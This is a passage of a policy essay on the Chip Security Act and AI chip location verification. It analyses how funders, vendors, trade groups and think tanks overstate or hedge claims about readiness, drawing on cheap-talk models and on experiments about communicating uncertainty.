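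Funders worried that clumsy lobbying could lock in a flawed policy or turn AI safety into a partisan issue. Such funders have reason to dislike overstated claims, which can do both. But the Center closed for several reasons, so its closure can't show how funders treat such claims. Some donors, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, supported the Center more than once. Others pay for public campaigning directly. The grant-listing site Granted AI has a Future of Life Institute call offering up to $5 million for outreach and grassroots organising.

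Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, is a clearer example of a funder's officer who valued caution. In 2021 he wrote that it was hard to identify policy goals that would clearly improve the odds of AI turning out well. In 2023 he called the proposals in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* "my own tentative opinions" and warned that he might easily change his mind. The second idea on the list, which Marginal Revolution reprinted in *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), was to require security features in the hardware of the most advanced chips.

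Applicants could have learned from that list that an important officer at a major funder was interested in chip mechanisms, and that he wrote about them with plenty of caveats. It was unusually easy for him to hedge, because he gave out grants and did not have to win them. A think tank with six months of money left might not feel free to write as cautiously.

Green-Lowe argued in 2025 that people in the field knew enough about the dangers to support regulation firmly, and that a tentative tone was no longer appropriate for most AI policies. But his argument was about whether rules would do more good than harm. Someone could be certain that the government should track exported chips without knowing whether a smuggler can fake the pings used to locate them.

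### Companies with something to sell

Commercial money creates a more direct interest, because a vendor can profit if the law requires its product. In a February 2026 paper, the American Security Fund (ASF), an advocacy non-profit, and GeoComply, which sells location technology, called ping-based verification "uniquely resilient".

ASF and GeoComply acknowledged that the method is technically challenging, because indirect cables, busy networks and equipment inside the data centre can all delay a reply. They wrote that a well-designed system could overcome these limits, a conclusion that suits GeoComply's interests because it might build such a system.

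They described the chip's secret key as "unextractable" and argued that nobody could make a chip appear closer to a server than it is. They left out the weakness most useful to a smuggler, which is that an owner who managed to extract the key could use a decoy. The laws of physics would then limit where the decoy could be, but not where the real chip could be. Tee and Happel later tried to close this loophole.

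The main precedent that ASF and GeoComply cite is also weaker than it looks. The US Treasury recommends that online financial companies use location data to avoid serving customers in sanctioned countries. Those companies usually check a customer's phone or laptop, and ASF and GeoComply themselves explain that AI chips need a different method.

In June 2026 six technology-tracking companies endorsed the bill, according to OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026). They told congressional leaders that it would close gaps in export controls and make American chip companies more competitive, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026). The technology trade group ITI (2025) had predicted the opposite effect on competitiveness, warning that Chinese chipmakers could market their products as "tracking-free".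 Both predictions are guesses about what foreign customers will want, and they provide little evidence about whether the checks would work.

The chip industry has an interest in making the checks look hard. Its customers may dislike them, and a manufacturer is paid for a chip whether or not a smuggler later moves it to China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimated that $5 billion to $7 billion worth of chips were diverted in 2024. The higher estimate for a global network of landmark servers is $12.5 million a year, although vendors could also charge for software and services. Chip companies therefore probably have far more money at stake than the vendors do, but this doesn't show that they want smuggling, which exposes them to investigations and stricter laws.

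The Semiconductor Industry Association and other groups also began lobbying earlier than their public statements suggest. Transformer reports that they wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2025, asking for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation. They wrote in the same month as the draft that doubled the bill's first deadline, and eight months before the association's public statement against the bill. This timing makes it more plausible that industry pressure led to the longer deadline, though the letter may have arrived after the draft.

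When both sides have money at stake, statements against the speaker's own interest are the most useful. Nvidia's acknowledgement that it could build a system to report location is better evidence of feasibility than anything a vendor has written. Likewise, the vendor's admission that congestion and indirect cables limit basic systems deserves more weight than the same complaint from a chip company.

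### What tax law requires of charities

Many US think tanks are charities, and tax rules give them a modest reason to keep their caveats. Under Treasury regulations, a charity can advocate a position and still count as educational if it gives a "sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for readers to reach their own conclusions. A federal appeals court ruled in 1980 that this test was unconstitutionally vague. The IRS has since published more specific warning signs that advocacy may not be educational, such as distorting the facts that support a viewpoint.

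A very similar test helps decide whether a report on a bill counts as lobbying. Charities may lobby only within limits. Under the spending formula many choose, a charity that spends $5 million a year on its charitable work can spend up to $400,000 of that on lobbying. A full and fair analysis doesn't count towards the limit, even if it takes a side, provided the charity makes it widely available and doesn't directly urge readers to act on the legislation.

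Suppose a charity publishes a report that backs the Chip Security Act and calls pings proven, without mentioning how few public tests have involved people trying to cheat. A reader couldn't form an independent opinion about smuggling from that report, so the charity might have to count its cost as lobbying, though it would be unlikely to lose its charitable status over one omission. The test requires the document to contain enough of the facts, but they can appear anywhere, so a caveat on page 7 could satisfy it even if no congressional office read past page 2.

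The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the American Security Fund are 501(c)(4) organisations. They aren't subject to those charities' limit on lobbying spending, and they don't have to pass the full-and-fair test to keep their tax status. The test therefore gave neither group a reason to qualify the phrases "secure and widely deployed" or "uniquely resilient".

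## How competition among policy organisations affects claims

Think tanks don't represent a bloc of voters, so their influence depends on officials seeing and believing their research. In *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise*, the political scientist Andrew Rich (2004) contrasts them with AARP, which also publishes research but influences Congress mainly because millions of older Americans belong to it. Think tanks also have many rivals. By Rich's count, the number of American think tanks grew from fewer than 70 in 1970 to more than 300 by the end of the century.

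Competition could lead a policy organisation to exaggerate its claims about chip mechanisms to get noticed, or to avoid exaggeration for fear that a rival would expose it.

### What the organisations compete for

Policy organisations compete for attention because congressional staff have time for only a few meetings a day, a committee hears a handful of witnesses, and a reporter may quote two or three experts. They also compete for well-connected staff and for credit when an idea becomes law. The sociologist Thomas Medvetz, in *Think Tanks and the Rise of Savvy Policy Entrepreneurs*, gives examples of both from the conservative Heritage Foundation. Jim DeMint left the US Senate to run Heritage, and Heritage had conceived the Massachusetts law that Democrats used as a model for much of President Obama's health reform.

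Medvetz argues that a successful think-tank expert has to sell arguments to politicians, journalists and funders at once. After the September 11 attacks, many experts dropped their earlier topics and proposed studies of terrorism. Medvetz concludes that research produced this way tends to be simplified and sometimes "outright pseudo-scientific".

Older institutions copied their newer rivals. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Medvetz's 2012 book describes how Brookings hired a full-time publicist, told its researchers to write opinion articles and invited journalists to weekly lectures. The book also argues, as quoted in On Think Tanks' *Book Review* (2014), that think tanks' need for recognition, money and press attention limits their capacity to challenge "the unspoken premises of policy debate". Chip policy has at least one counterexample, since CSIS publicly asked whether technical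 controls could substitute for enforcement by institutions.

Medvetz's work is better evidence of what the job demands than of how often the resulting claims are wrong. *The Politics of Expertise in Congress and the News Media* (Rich, 2001) comes closer to testing the latter. It tracked 66 think tanks in congressional testimony and three national newspapers between 1991 and 1995. Think tanks with a reputation for credibility received more attention, and more substantive attention, than ideological ones that marketed themselves heavily. Congressional staff and journalists slightly favoured the credible ones for guidance, but turned to the heavy marketers to build support for an idea, in staged hearings or on editorial pages.

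Policy organisations can get attention with confident claims, which help staff defend a position, or with guidance, which helps them reach one. Akerlof and colleagues found that congressional staff used science to support an existing position about four times as often as to reach a new one. If chip policy is similar, there is more demand for confident claims than for guidance.

Rich's figures are three decades old, and attention may build reputation as well as result from it, because staff may trust the names they see most. The political scientist James Savage went further in a review quoted by the publisher of Rich's 2004 book, concluding that think tanks lose the influence they seek as they become more ideological and court media attention.

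### When every group says "ready"

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that carry no direct penalty for the speaker and that the listener can't check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model, in which an informed sender advises a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. If they want somewhat different things, the sender can credibly say only that the truth lies within a range. The closer their preferences are, the more informative the answer can be.

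A version in Wolitzky's lecture notes, *Cheap Talk* (2024), shows how vague the answer gets. Let a mechanism's readiness r be a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A lawmaker wants to commit to the mechanism exactly as far as r justifies, while an advocate wants a commitment of r + b, where b is the advocate's bias. Suppose the advocate can say either "ready" or "not ready", and switches at some cutoff c. The lawmaker responds to each word with the average of its range, which is c/2 for "not ready" and (1 + c)/2 for "ready". An advocate whose mechanism is exactly at the cutoff must find both responses equally good, so

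(c + b) − c/2 = (1 + c)/2 − (c + b)

which gives c = 1/2 − 2b. With a small bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. The advocate says "ready" about everything from 0.3 upwards, and the lawmaker treats all of it as 0.65. Once b reaches 0.25 the cutoff is zero, and the lawmaker learns nothing.

Competition for credit can make policy groups more likely to overstate readiness, because each group wants its own mechanism in the bill. Imagine ten groups promoting ten mechanisms, of which four are ready. If all ten groups say theirs is ready, a lawmaker who picks one at random has a 40% chance of getting a ready mechanism, the same as if no group had made a claim. If three of the other six groups admit that theirs isn't ready, the chance rises to four in seven, or 57%. This helps the lawmaker and the four groups whose mechanisms are ready, but the three honest groups lose their chance of being chosen.

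A comparison between two options can be credible even when plain praise of either is not. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who wants to make a sale but doesn't mind which one the buyer chooses. Saying truthfully which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the seller gains nothing by lying. Likewise, an advocate who wants some chip mechanism adopted can credibly say that location checks are closer to ready than on-chip metering, as Aarne and Fist's separate estimates implied. The comparison is less credible from a group whose reputation or product depends on one of the two.

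In the model, lawmakers understand the advocates' incentives and discount what they hear. Advocates can still mislead a lawmaker who trusts them. Unlike the claims in the model, some claims about readiness can be verified. For example, anyone with an H100 can check whether it responds to a ping.

### When rivals bring out the facts

In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) study rivals who persuade with evidence. Each rival chooses which tests to run, everyone sees the results, and nobody can fake them. They give an example in which having more rivals leads to less evidence.

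Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any customer. Half the customers will buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half will buy a drug only if its chance of working well is above 50%. Each company can either let customers find out whether its drug works well for them or reveal nothing.

| What the companies do | First company's share of customers | Second company's share |
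|---|---|---|
| Neither reveals | 25% | 25% |
| Only the first reveals | 20% | 40% |
| Both reveal | 34% | 34% |

Each company sells more by revealing nothing about its drug, whatever its rival does, so customers learn nothing, even though both companies would sell more if they agreed to reveal everything. If each company can also test the other's drug, each wants to expose its rival, and customers can learn everything.

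The general condition is that each sender alone can reveal any additional information that all the senders could reveal together. If that holds, competition can't leave the audience less informed than collusion would. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that tests are free, that the senders act at the same time and have no private knowledge, and that no sender can obscure another's evidence.

The chip debate meets few of these conditions. Outsiders can time a chip's replies, but Nvidia knows far more about its own firmware and key storage. A serious attempt to steal a key from a chip takes a laboratory and skilled staff. Policy organisations respond to one another over months, and a busy congressional office can easily miss one good test among twenty briefings.

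Competition among policy organisations may lead them to reveal more information, but this isn't guaranteed. In a laboratory experiment, Wu and Ye, in *Competition in Persuasion*, compared a single sender with two competing senders who revealed information publicly, one after the other. The two competing senders revealed more in total. But the experiment's rules ensured that the evidence was public and honest, and nobody enforces such rules in a policy debate.

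An older result by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, which Gentzkow and Kamenica describe, suggests why the chip debate might stall. If senders can prove what they know, and someone always wants the truth known, whatever it is, then all of it comes out. Suppose stealing a chip's key is cheap. Campaigners for location checks would not want to prove it. Nvidia's trade association could use the proof against the bill, but a public demonstration could hurt Nvidia's sales, because the company markets the chips' ability to prove their identity and state as a feature for customers with confidential data. Independent researchers such as Tee and Happel have the best reason to publish, since they are neither promoting a bill nor selling chips. This may partly explain why the two sides argued for so long about technology that so few people had tested.

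Another remedy in the theory is to punish disagreement. Wolitzky describes a receiver with two informed advisers who takes an action both of them hate whenever their advice conflicts, which gives both a reason to be truthful. Congress has no such action available. When advocates and the chip industry disagree, Congress can most easily do nothing, which suits the industry.

### The trade associations and the Catch-22

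Industry groups began competing with policy organisations over the Chip Security Act soon after lawmakers introduced it. On 21 July 2025, seven trade associations, including the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and TechNet, asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to consider alternatives before voting on the bill. The committee's draft with the longer deadline is dated six days earlier, so the letter can't have caused that change, although its signatories may have lobbied before they wrote it.

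The associations objected that nobody had validated the technology at global scale, tested it against adversaries or tested its reliability and security. They wanted the standards agency NIST to lead a full feasibility review, and they wanted any technical solution to prove highly secure and scalable before Congress wrote it into law.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that nobody can validate a system at global scale without deploying it, and called a feasibility study "unnecessary delay".

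The Catch-22 could be escaped if a company deployed the technology without a legal mandate. Nvidia later did so, and by late 2026 its location tool covered more than 100,000 chips with no such law in force. But only a chip company could have run such a trial, and the associations demanding the evidence represented chip companies. The Action Fund was right that their demand was unfair, at least while their members were free to run the trial and hadn't.

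The complaint about adversaries was stronger. It involves no Catch-22, because a hired team could attack a few dozen chips in a laboratory without any global deployment. The Action Fund answered by citing the H100 prototypes and Nvidia's remark about feasibility, but neither shows whether a smuggler could fake a reply.

The Action Fund also wrote that the associations wanted "years of additional review", though they had proposed neither a length nor a deadline. Fear of a long review was reasonable, because NIST's contest to choose the AES encryption standard ran from 1997 to 2001. The associations also proposed no standard for passing the review. They called statutory technology requirements "a tool of last resort", so they might have opposed a mandate even after a successful review.

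Both sides had a better argument than the one they emphasised most. The associations could have asked for a six-month attack on working chips, with public results. The Action Fund could have agreed and still argued for passing the bill, which by then allowed audits.

Both sides also overstated the bill in the argument over kill switches. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposed the bill, wrote that chipmakers would "in effect" install a kill switch on their products, but the Senate bill only directed officials to examine ways of modifying the functionality of smuggled chips. The Action Fund replied that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quoted states only that nobody may read the bill as requiring them, without banning them. The economist Charles Manski calls this sort of exchange "dueling certitudes".

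Each side's certainty made it riskier for the other to concede anything. The Action Fund quoted Nvidia's remark about feasibility under a heading about what "Nvidia itself admits". A company lawyer who saw that would probably advise engineers to say less. This risk may be one reason Nvidia's representatives, according to Foster, never put their private assurances in writing.

Advocates also risked having their caveats used against them. If one had written that nobody knew how hard the keys were to steal, the next industry letter could have quoted it. TechNet was still calling the solutions "largely untested at scale" when it argued for "Standards Before Statutes", which would have technical experts evaluate the mechanisms before Congress required any. A single unsolved problem is enough to refute an advocate who calls the mechanisms "proven", though an opponent who responds by calling the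 whole idea infeasible can be refuted with a single prototype.

The bill's drafters compromised between industry and advocates in Huizenga's June 2026 amendment, which puts an assessment before the first requirement. This would give industry its review while giving advocates a deadline for that review to lead to action.

### Criticising an ally's bill

Allies may also keep quiet about a bill's weaknesses. Opponents can do more damage by quoting a friendly expert's doubts than by stating their own, so a think tank that wants the bill to pass has a reason to raise its doubts privately or not at all. Gentzkow and Kamenica note a similar problem when parties trying to persuade a decision-maker take turns disclosing information. Each may withhold something it would like to reveal because revealing it would prompt others to disclose something more damaging to its case.

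Silence is hard to interpret, though, because a group that doesn't criticise an ally's claim may agree with it, may never have read it or may have no staff to spare. People in the field also complain that groups coordinate too little. In an online discussion of AI policy, a member of CeSIA, a French AI safety group, described the movement as highly uncoordinated, with everyone pushing their own idea. An advocate who had tried to build coordination among US groups replied that the effort had helped somewhat, but that organisations with different funders, principles and interests wouldn't unite behind one task just because they shared information. Groups that can't agree on a proposal would probably struggle to enforce an agreement not to criticise one another's claims.

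Some sympathisers publicly voiced doubts about the bill or the technology, including Green-Lowe, CSET, and Avellar and Grunewald, whose institute had done much to promote location checks. None named an organisation that had overstated the technology's readiness, so a congressional aide who read them all would still not have known which campaign pages overstated it.

Rehman, by contrast, criticised the bill as too slow and too weak, objecting, for example, that it allows but doesn't require Commerce to keep a record of every exported advanced chip's location and user. Rehman was writing on a personal blog, disclaimed any legal experience and had no meetings with congressional staff that the criticism could jeopardise. Criticism of this kind does little harm to a coalition, because opponents of the bill can't easily use a demand for a tougher one.

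Policy organisations can cause trouble for their allies without criticising them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law cited two reports from January 2024, one from RAND and one from the Center for a New American Security, to argue that officials might go on to require kill switches. Both reports had proposed mechanisms much more ambitious than location checks, such as chips that need a renewable licence. The researchers were competing as usual by proposing new ideas, but opponents could then present those ideas as the hidden purpose of a narrower bill. That gave the bill's supporters a reason to distance themselves from those proposals, and the Action Fund did so in its reply by insisting that location software couldn't disable a chip.

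Trade associations are coalitions too, and their letters have to satisfy members with different products and worries. The easiest way to do that is to include everyone's objections. This could explain why the SIA called the mandates potentially infeasible while, by Foster's account, one of its members was privately saying the opposite.

### Does it pay to be the careful one?

If every group says its proposals are ready, an organisation that says which mechanisms are not ready should stand out. Lawmakers would also have a reason to believe it. In Crawford and Sobel's model, advice can carry more information when the adviser and the listener want similar things, and an assessor with no favourite mechanism wants roughly what the lawmaker wants. University centres are a good place to test this, because they have less need to get a particular bill passed.

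Universities do badly when judged on press attention alone. Rich compared references in the Washington Post during the debate over renewing welfare reform, from January to April 2002. Four think tanks received twelve between them, while Harvard, Princeton, Berkeley and the University of Wisconsin, all with well-known welfare scholars, received two. Rich calls this a crude measure, and one newspaper over four months can't establish much. But he also argues, plausibly, that the gap exists because academics advance their careers through journals and tend to move on to the next study instead of promoting the last one.

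The people who carry out policy may trust universities more than think tanks. Public Health Post describes research on policy analysts in Canadian provincial governments, who were sceptical of think tanks whose conclusions always seemed to match their ideology. The analysts relied heavily on a report's source to judge its credibility, and the article warns that they may give academic research "a free pass". If so, an overconfident professor would benefit from the university's name as much as a cautious one.

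Careful assessments can reach favourable conclusions. Harack and colleagues at Oxford deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about the technology and politics of verifying international AI agreements, and still found that many agreements could be verified without speculative advances. Those assumptions make the finding more convincing. However, assessors' own incentives could lead them to understate readiness. A centre that depends on research grants can gain from finding unresolved problems, since each one is a reason to fund another study.

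CSET, a university centre that works on current policy, combines the two models. Its 2026 study got attention, including an author interview and news coverage of its accuracy estimate. But it came out sixteen months after the bill was introduced and six months after the committee approved it. The flexible rule it recommended resembled one that had been in the drafts since July 2025, so CSET can't take credit for that part of the text. The IAPS study, which was shorter and more tentative, had appeared a year before the bill, early enough to influence it.

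The timing would suit the Commerce Department better. The department would have to send Congress its recommendations after the bill became law, and a comparison of each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it finds would be far more useful for writing them than a campaign page.

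## Are hedged proposals ignored?

Advocates who call a mechanism ready often defend this by saying that lawmakers ignore hedged proposals, meaning those that state their uncertainties, conditions or missing evidence alongside the recommendation. If Congress does ignore such proposals, an advocate who admits the doubts about location checks gives up most of their influence over the law. Otherwise, advocates who hide those doubts mislead people without gaining any influence.

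### The case for leaving the doubts out

A congressional aide may have ten minutes for a proposal, and time spent on its weaknesses leaves less for its purpose. Opponents will quote any weakness acknowledged in the proposal. Rival groups will pitch their own ideas, and a committee chair with room for one amendment may well choose a mechanism described as working over one described as probably working, even if the two are equally mature.

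An honest estimate can mislead when everyone else exaggerates. Suppose advocates routinely promise mechanisms in half the time they will take, and aides have learned to double any estimate they hear. An aide who hears an honest estimate of 12 to 24 months will then expect 24 to 48. Aides can avoid this mistake only if they know which advocates are careful.

In *Communicating Uncertainty*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff writes that expert advice can do harm if it "is so hesitant that other, overstated claims push it aside". But he also thinks it can do harm by making people too confident, and he concludes that experts should tell decision-makers candidly what they don't know.

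Green-Lowe was blunter, telling researchers in 2025 that a charity's tax status did not require them to hedge every opinion with "maybe", "could" or "warrants further research". He thought an organisation too timid to state its opinions firmly was failing to do what the public gives it tax relief for.

The economist Charles Manski disagrees with the argument that hedged proposals are ignored, but he has collected stories that support it. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), he retells one about an adviser who gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range. Johnson supposedly replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." At a conference in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told Manski that a client needs a point estimate, not a bound. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, expected Congress to be highly displeased if the office expressed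 uncertainty in its official predictions.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, whom Manski also quotes, offers stronger evidence than these anecdotes and expectations. He wrote in 1963 that statistical agencies had more than once risked losing funding from Congress because people suspected their figures weren't perfectly accurate. If so, agencies had a financial reason to hide errors that every statistician knew about.

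### Three things people call hedging

Green-Lowe objected to writers who won't commit themselves, while Hausman objected to a range, which can be a firm and precise claim. A third kind of hedge makes a recommendation depend on a result.

| Kind of hedge | How an advocate might put it |
|---|---|
| Vague wording | "Location checks could help to reduce smuggling, but significant uncertainties remain." |
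| Stated range | "The firmware update would take Nvidia 6 to 12 months." |
| Conditional recommendation | "Require pings if they survive a public attack test, and surprise inspections if they don't." |

In these invented examples, an aide can't use the vague sentence because it fits both a mechanism that will work next month and one that will never work. The aide can plan around the range, and an engineer can dispute it. The conditional sentence includes a decision for either outcome.

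People often use vague wording when they could give a range. Manski complained in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* that experts recognised the pandemic's uncertainties in words but had not measured them well. Similarly, many writers on chip policy mention that a smuggler might extract a chip's secret key, but few estimate what that would cost.

Green-Lowe does not seem to object to estimates given as ranges. In the same essay where he mocked "maybe" and "could", he asked researchers to narrow the range of plausible estimates for how long chip features would take to develop and what they would cost.

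### Manski's case against false certainty

Manski calls a firm prediction "incredible certitude" when the evidence is too weak to support it. *Policy analysis with incredible certitude* (Manski, 2011) sorts the practices that produce it into six types. The right-hand column applies them to location checks.

| Type | What happens | How it could look for location checks |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional certitude | People accept a prediction as true although it may not be | Treating CBO's $12 million estimate as the known cost of the Chip Security Act |
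| Dueling certitudes | Two sides make contradictory predictions from different assumptions | "Proven" against "simply not feasible" |
| Conflating science and advocacy | An analyst picks assumptions that lead to a conclusion chosen in advance | Assuming nobody can extract a key because the bill needs pings to work |
| Wishful extrapolation | An analyst extends a result using assumptions that don't hold | Inferring from a cooperative H100 owner how a smuggler's chip will behave |
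| Illogical certitude | An analyst draws a conclusion that doesn't follow | Taking a slow reply as proof that a chip is in China |
| Media overreach | Journalists report a finding too early or too strongly | Describing a prototype as a product |

Manski accepts that researchers have reasons to sound certain. He wrote in 1995, and repeated in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026), that the public is impatient for solutions and rewards "simple analyses leading to unequivocal policy recommendations". He calls the temptation to sound certain a lure and tests three arguments for giving in to it.

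One argument for leaving out hedges is that people can't cope psychologically with uncertainty. Manski looked for evidence of this and found that clinicians recognise intolerance of uncertainty as part of generalised anxiety disorder. But surveys in various countries found that 3% to 7% of people have that disorder at some point in their lives. Most people handle uncertainty in a variety of ways, and some experiments suggest that it can make pleasant events more enjoyable.

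Another argument is that a single assumption makes decisions easier. Manski grants that it saves effort, but an official who acts as if one prediction is true has no reason to pay for more information or to keep a second option.

Suppose, for example, that the Commerce Department can spend its budget on location pings, inspections or both. If pings are hard to fake, they catch 80% of smuggled chips, and if they are easy to fake, they catch 10%. Inspections catch 30% either way. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that spending half the budget on a method catches half as many chips. An official who is certain that pings are hard to fake will spend the whole budget on them.

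An official who admits to not knowing could use a rule called minimax regret, which keeps the worst possible shortfall as small as possible. If a share x of the budget goes to pings, the department falls short of the best choice by

50(1 − x) percentage points if pings are hard to fake, and 20x if they are easy to fake.

The larger of the two possible shortfalls is smallest when they are equal, at x = 5/7. The official should therefore put about 71% into pings and the rest into inspections. This limits the shortfall to about 14 points, compared with up to 20 if everything goes to pings and up to 50 if everything goes to inspections. Manski has shown that in problems of this type the rule always recommends a mixture when the better option is uncertain, but an official who is certain which option is better never considers one.

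The last argument is that a group sometimes has to agree on a single number. Manski accepts this for accounting. The Census Bureau, for example, must produce one population figure for each state so that House seats can be divided among the states. Even then, he wants the people who produce the number to explain its limits. He suggests that CBO give Congress a low and a high estimate for each bill, plus a single figure if the accounts require one. A bill likewise needs one deadline, but its supporters can write "one year" into the text and tell lawmakers that engineers' estimates run from six months to two years.

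Manski has a good answer to the claim that officials can't use ranges. His answer to advocates who fear losing is weaker, because an aide who is comfortable with uncertainty can still pick a rival who expresses none. Manski says that researchers may gain privately from sounding certain, but that this gives society no reason to encourage it. This is true, but an advocate who believes a bill would prevent a catastrophe thinks society gains too. Experiments could test whether cautious proposals actually lose.

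### What officials do with uncertain evidence

The most relevant experiment involves people who work on aid programmes. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. The respondents resemble congressional aides more than members of Congress, which is useful because senior officials often rely on briefings from aides.

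In one part of the study, 308 participants divided money between cash transfers to families, school meals and further research. Vivalt and Coville later carried out one participant's allocation, picked at random. Everyone saw results from actual evaluations, but some saw cash-transfer results with narrow confidence intervals (2 percentage points either side of the estimate) and others saw wide ones (5 points either side).

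Participants gave cash transfers 36.4% of the money on average. Those who saw wide intervals gave 8.4 percentage points less than those who saw narrow ones, and the true difference is probably between about 4 and 12 points. The 8.4-point reduction is slightly larger than the 7.1-point increase from raising the programme's estimated effect by one percentage point.

This is the best evidence that uncertainty reduces support for a proposal, but it doesn't show that admitting uncertainty does. Both groups saw an interval, but one group's evidence was more precise, and a sensible person should prefer to fund the programme with better evidence. To measure the effect of admitting uncertainty, an experimenter would have to show some people an estimate with a wide interval and others the same estimate without one, then compare how much money each group gave.

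Some of the money also went to further research rather than to the rival programme. The research share rose by 5.7 points, about two-thirds of what cash transfers lost, although that estimate is less certain. If congressional staff reacted similarly, an advocate who admitted doubts about pings might lose some support for a mandate and gain some for a trial, which would count as a loss for an advocate who wants only the mandate.

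Vivalt and Coville also found signs that people underreact to uncertainty, which they call variance neglect. Someone who follows the rules of probability should give a new estimate a weight of

k = V / (V + S)

where V is the variance of the person's existing belief and S is the variance of the new estimate. Suppose an aide thinks a firmware update will take 24 months, with a standard deviation of 6, and an engineer then estimates 12 months. If the engineer's standard deviation is 3 months, k is 36/45, or 0.8, and the aide should revise the estimate to 14.4 months. If it is 12 months, k is 36/180, or 0.2, and the aide should move only to 21.6. An aide with severe variance neglect would end up in about the same place both times, perhaps at 18.

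Such an aide trusts the uncertain engineer's estimate too much and the precise engineer's too little. This is bad for policy, but it should reassure advocates who fear stating a wide range. Vivalt and Coville estimate that cash transfers would have lost 14.5 points because of the wide intervals, rather than 8.4, if participants had read the intervals correctly. They caution against relying too heavily on that calculation, and their statistical tests for variance neglect gave mixed results.

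A follow-up with online workers suggests that confidence intervals are hard to read. Participants could spend tokens to see a study's result. They offered about 22 tokens for the most precise result and 17 for the least precise, whereas someone applying probability theory to the same beliefs would have offered about 40 and 5. They also offered more for a 99% confidence interval than for a 95% interval that contained the same information. When the experimenters gave the study's sample size instead, the offers ranged from 26 for the most precise result to 15 for the least, a little closer to what probability theory recommends.

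For a chip proposal, this suggests giving counts. "Attackers faked the location of 3 chips out of 50" is probably easier to use than a confidence interval for the rate of successful attacks.

Elected politicians also pay some attention to the quality of evidence. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) gave each of 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mainly mayors, 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. The officials could trade some of these tickets for the results of a study on early childhood programmes. They offered about 45 tickets on average, and about 9% more for a large study than for a small one.

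Like the aid workers, the officials noticed uncertainty but reacted to it too little. They changed their beliefs more when a study was larger. Under standard assumptions, the weight a reader puts on a study relative to prior belief should rise in proportion to its sample size. A US study with 4,667 participants therefore deserved 38 times the relative weight of a Michigan study with 123, but the officials gave it only about 5 times as much.

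Hjort and colleagues then tested whether evidence changes what governments do. They randomly invited some of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session about research on reminder letters to taxpayers, and 38% of those invited came. One to two years later, 32% of the municipalities whose mayors weren't invited were using the letters. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality used them by 10 percentage points. Averaged over all invited mayors, whether or not they attended, the increase was about 4 points.

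The result counts against the idea that politicians ignore research. But reminder letters are cheap and simple, and several trials had shown that they work, so the presenter had little to hedge about. Nobody in the experiment heard a more hedged version of the presentation. The experiment is good evidence for promoting mature tools, such as inspections, but little evidence about how to present pings.

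No published experiment appears to have tested how legislators or their staff respond to the same proposal with different amounts of stated uncertainty. Claims about how Congress reacts to hedging therefore rest on experience, on anecdotes such as Lyndon Johnson's reported remark that ranges are for cattle, and on studies of people who are not legislators or their staff.

### What the public does with it

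Psychologists have tested how the public responds to different ways of expressing uncertainty much more thoroughly. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

In the first experiment, some participants read that the United Kingdom had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others read the same figure with a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other participants read similar texts about tigers in India or global temperature. Trust in the numbers averaged 4.52 among participants who read no statement of uncertainty, 4.31 among those who read a range and 3.51 among those who read the verbal statement. The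 difference between the first two averages was small enough to be due to chance.

The figures below combine the results of the four online experiments and are in standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Wording | Effect on trust in the number | Effect on trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Figure with a numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Figure with an explicit verbal statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |

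Giving a range slightly reduced readers' trust in the number and barely affected their trust in its source. Saying only that the number could be "higher or lower" reduced trust in the number more than three times as much. One likely reason is that this wording leaves readers to guess how large the error is. Readers who saw it thought the figure was more uncertain than readers of the range did, although the two versions were meant to be equivalent.

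In one of the experiments, trust fell when a range appeared without a central figure or when a figure was followed by a plus-or-minus sign, but not when a range in brackets followed the central figure. Writing "an estimated 116,000" did not lower trust either, but it also did not convey to readers that the number was uncertain. An advocate who writes that a mechanism would take "an estimated year" has probably not made readers aware that the timeline is uncertain.

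The pattern also held for migration to Britain, a divisive subject. Participants who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but they reacted to the stated uncertainty in much the same way as everyone else. Readers of the BBC website noticed a range around the unemployment rate, but it did not lower their trust in the figure or the statisticians.

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, examined 48 experiments and distinguished four kinds of uncertainty, including measurement error and disagreement among experts. Showing experts in conflict caused most of the damage to credibility, while numerical error ranges generally had neutral or positive effects. If the same holds for chip policy, the public dispute between the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the trade associations may have hurt the credibility of location checks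 more than publishing an error range would have.

### Trusting a number and backing a bill

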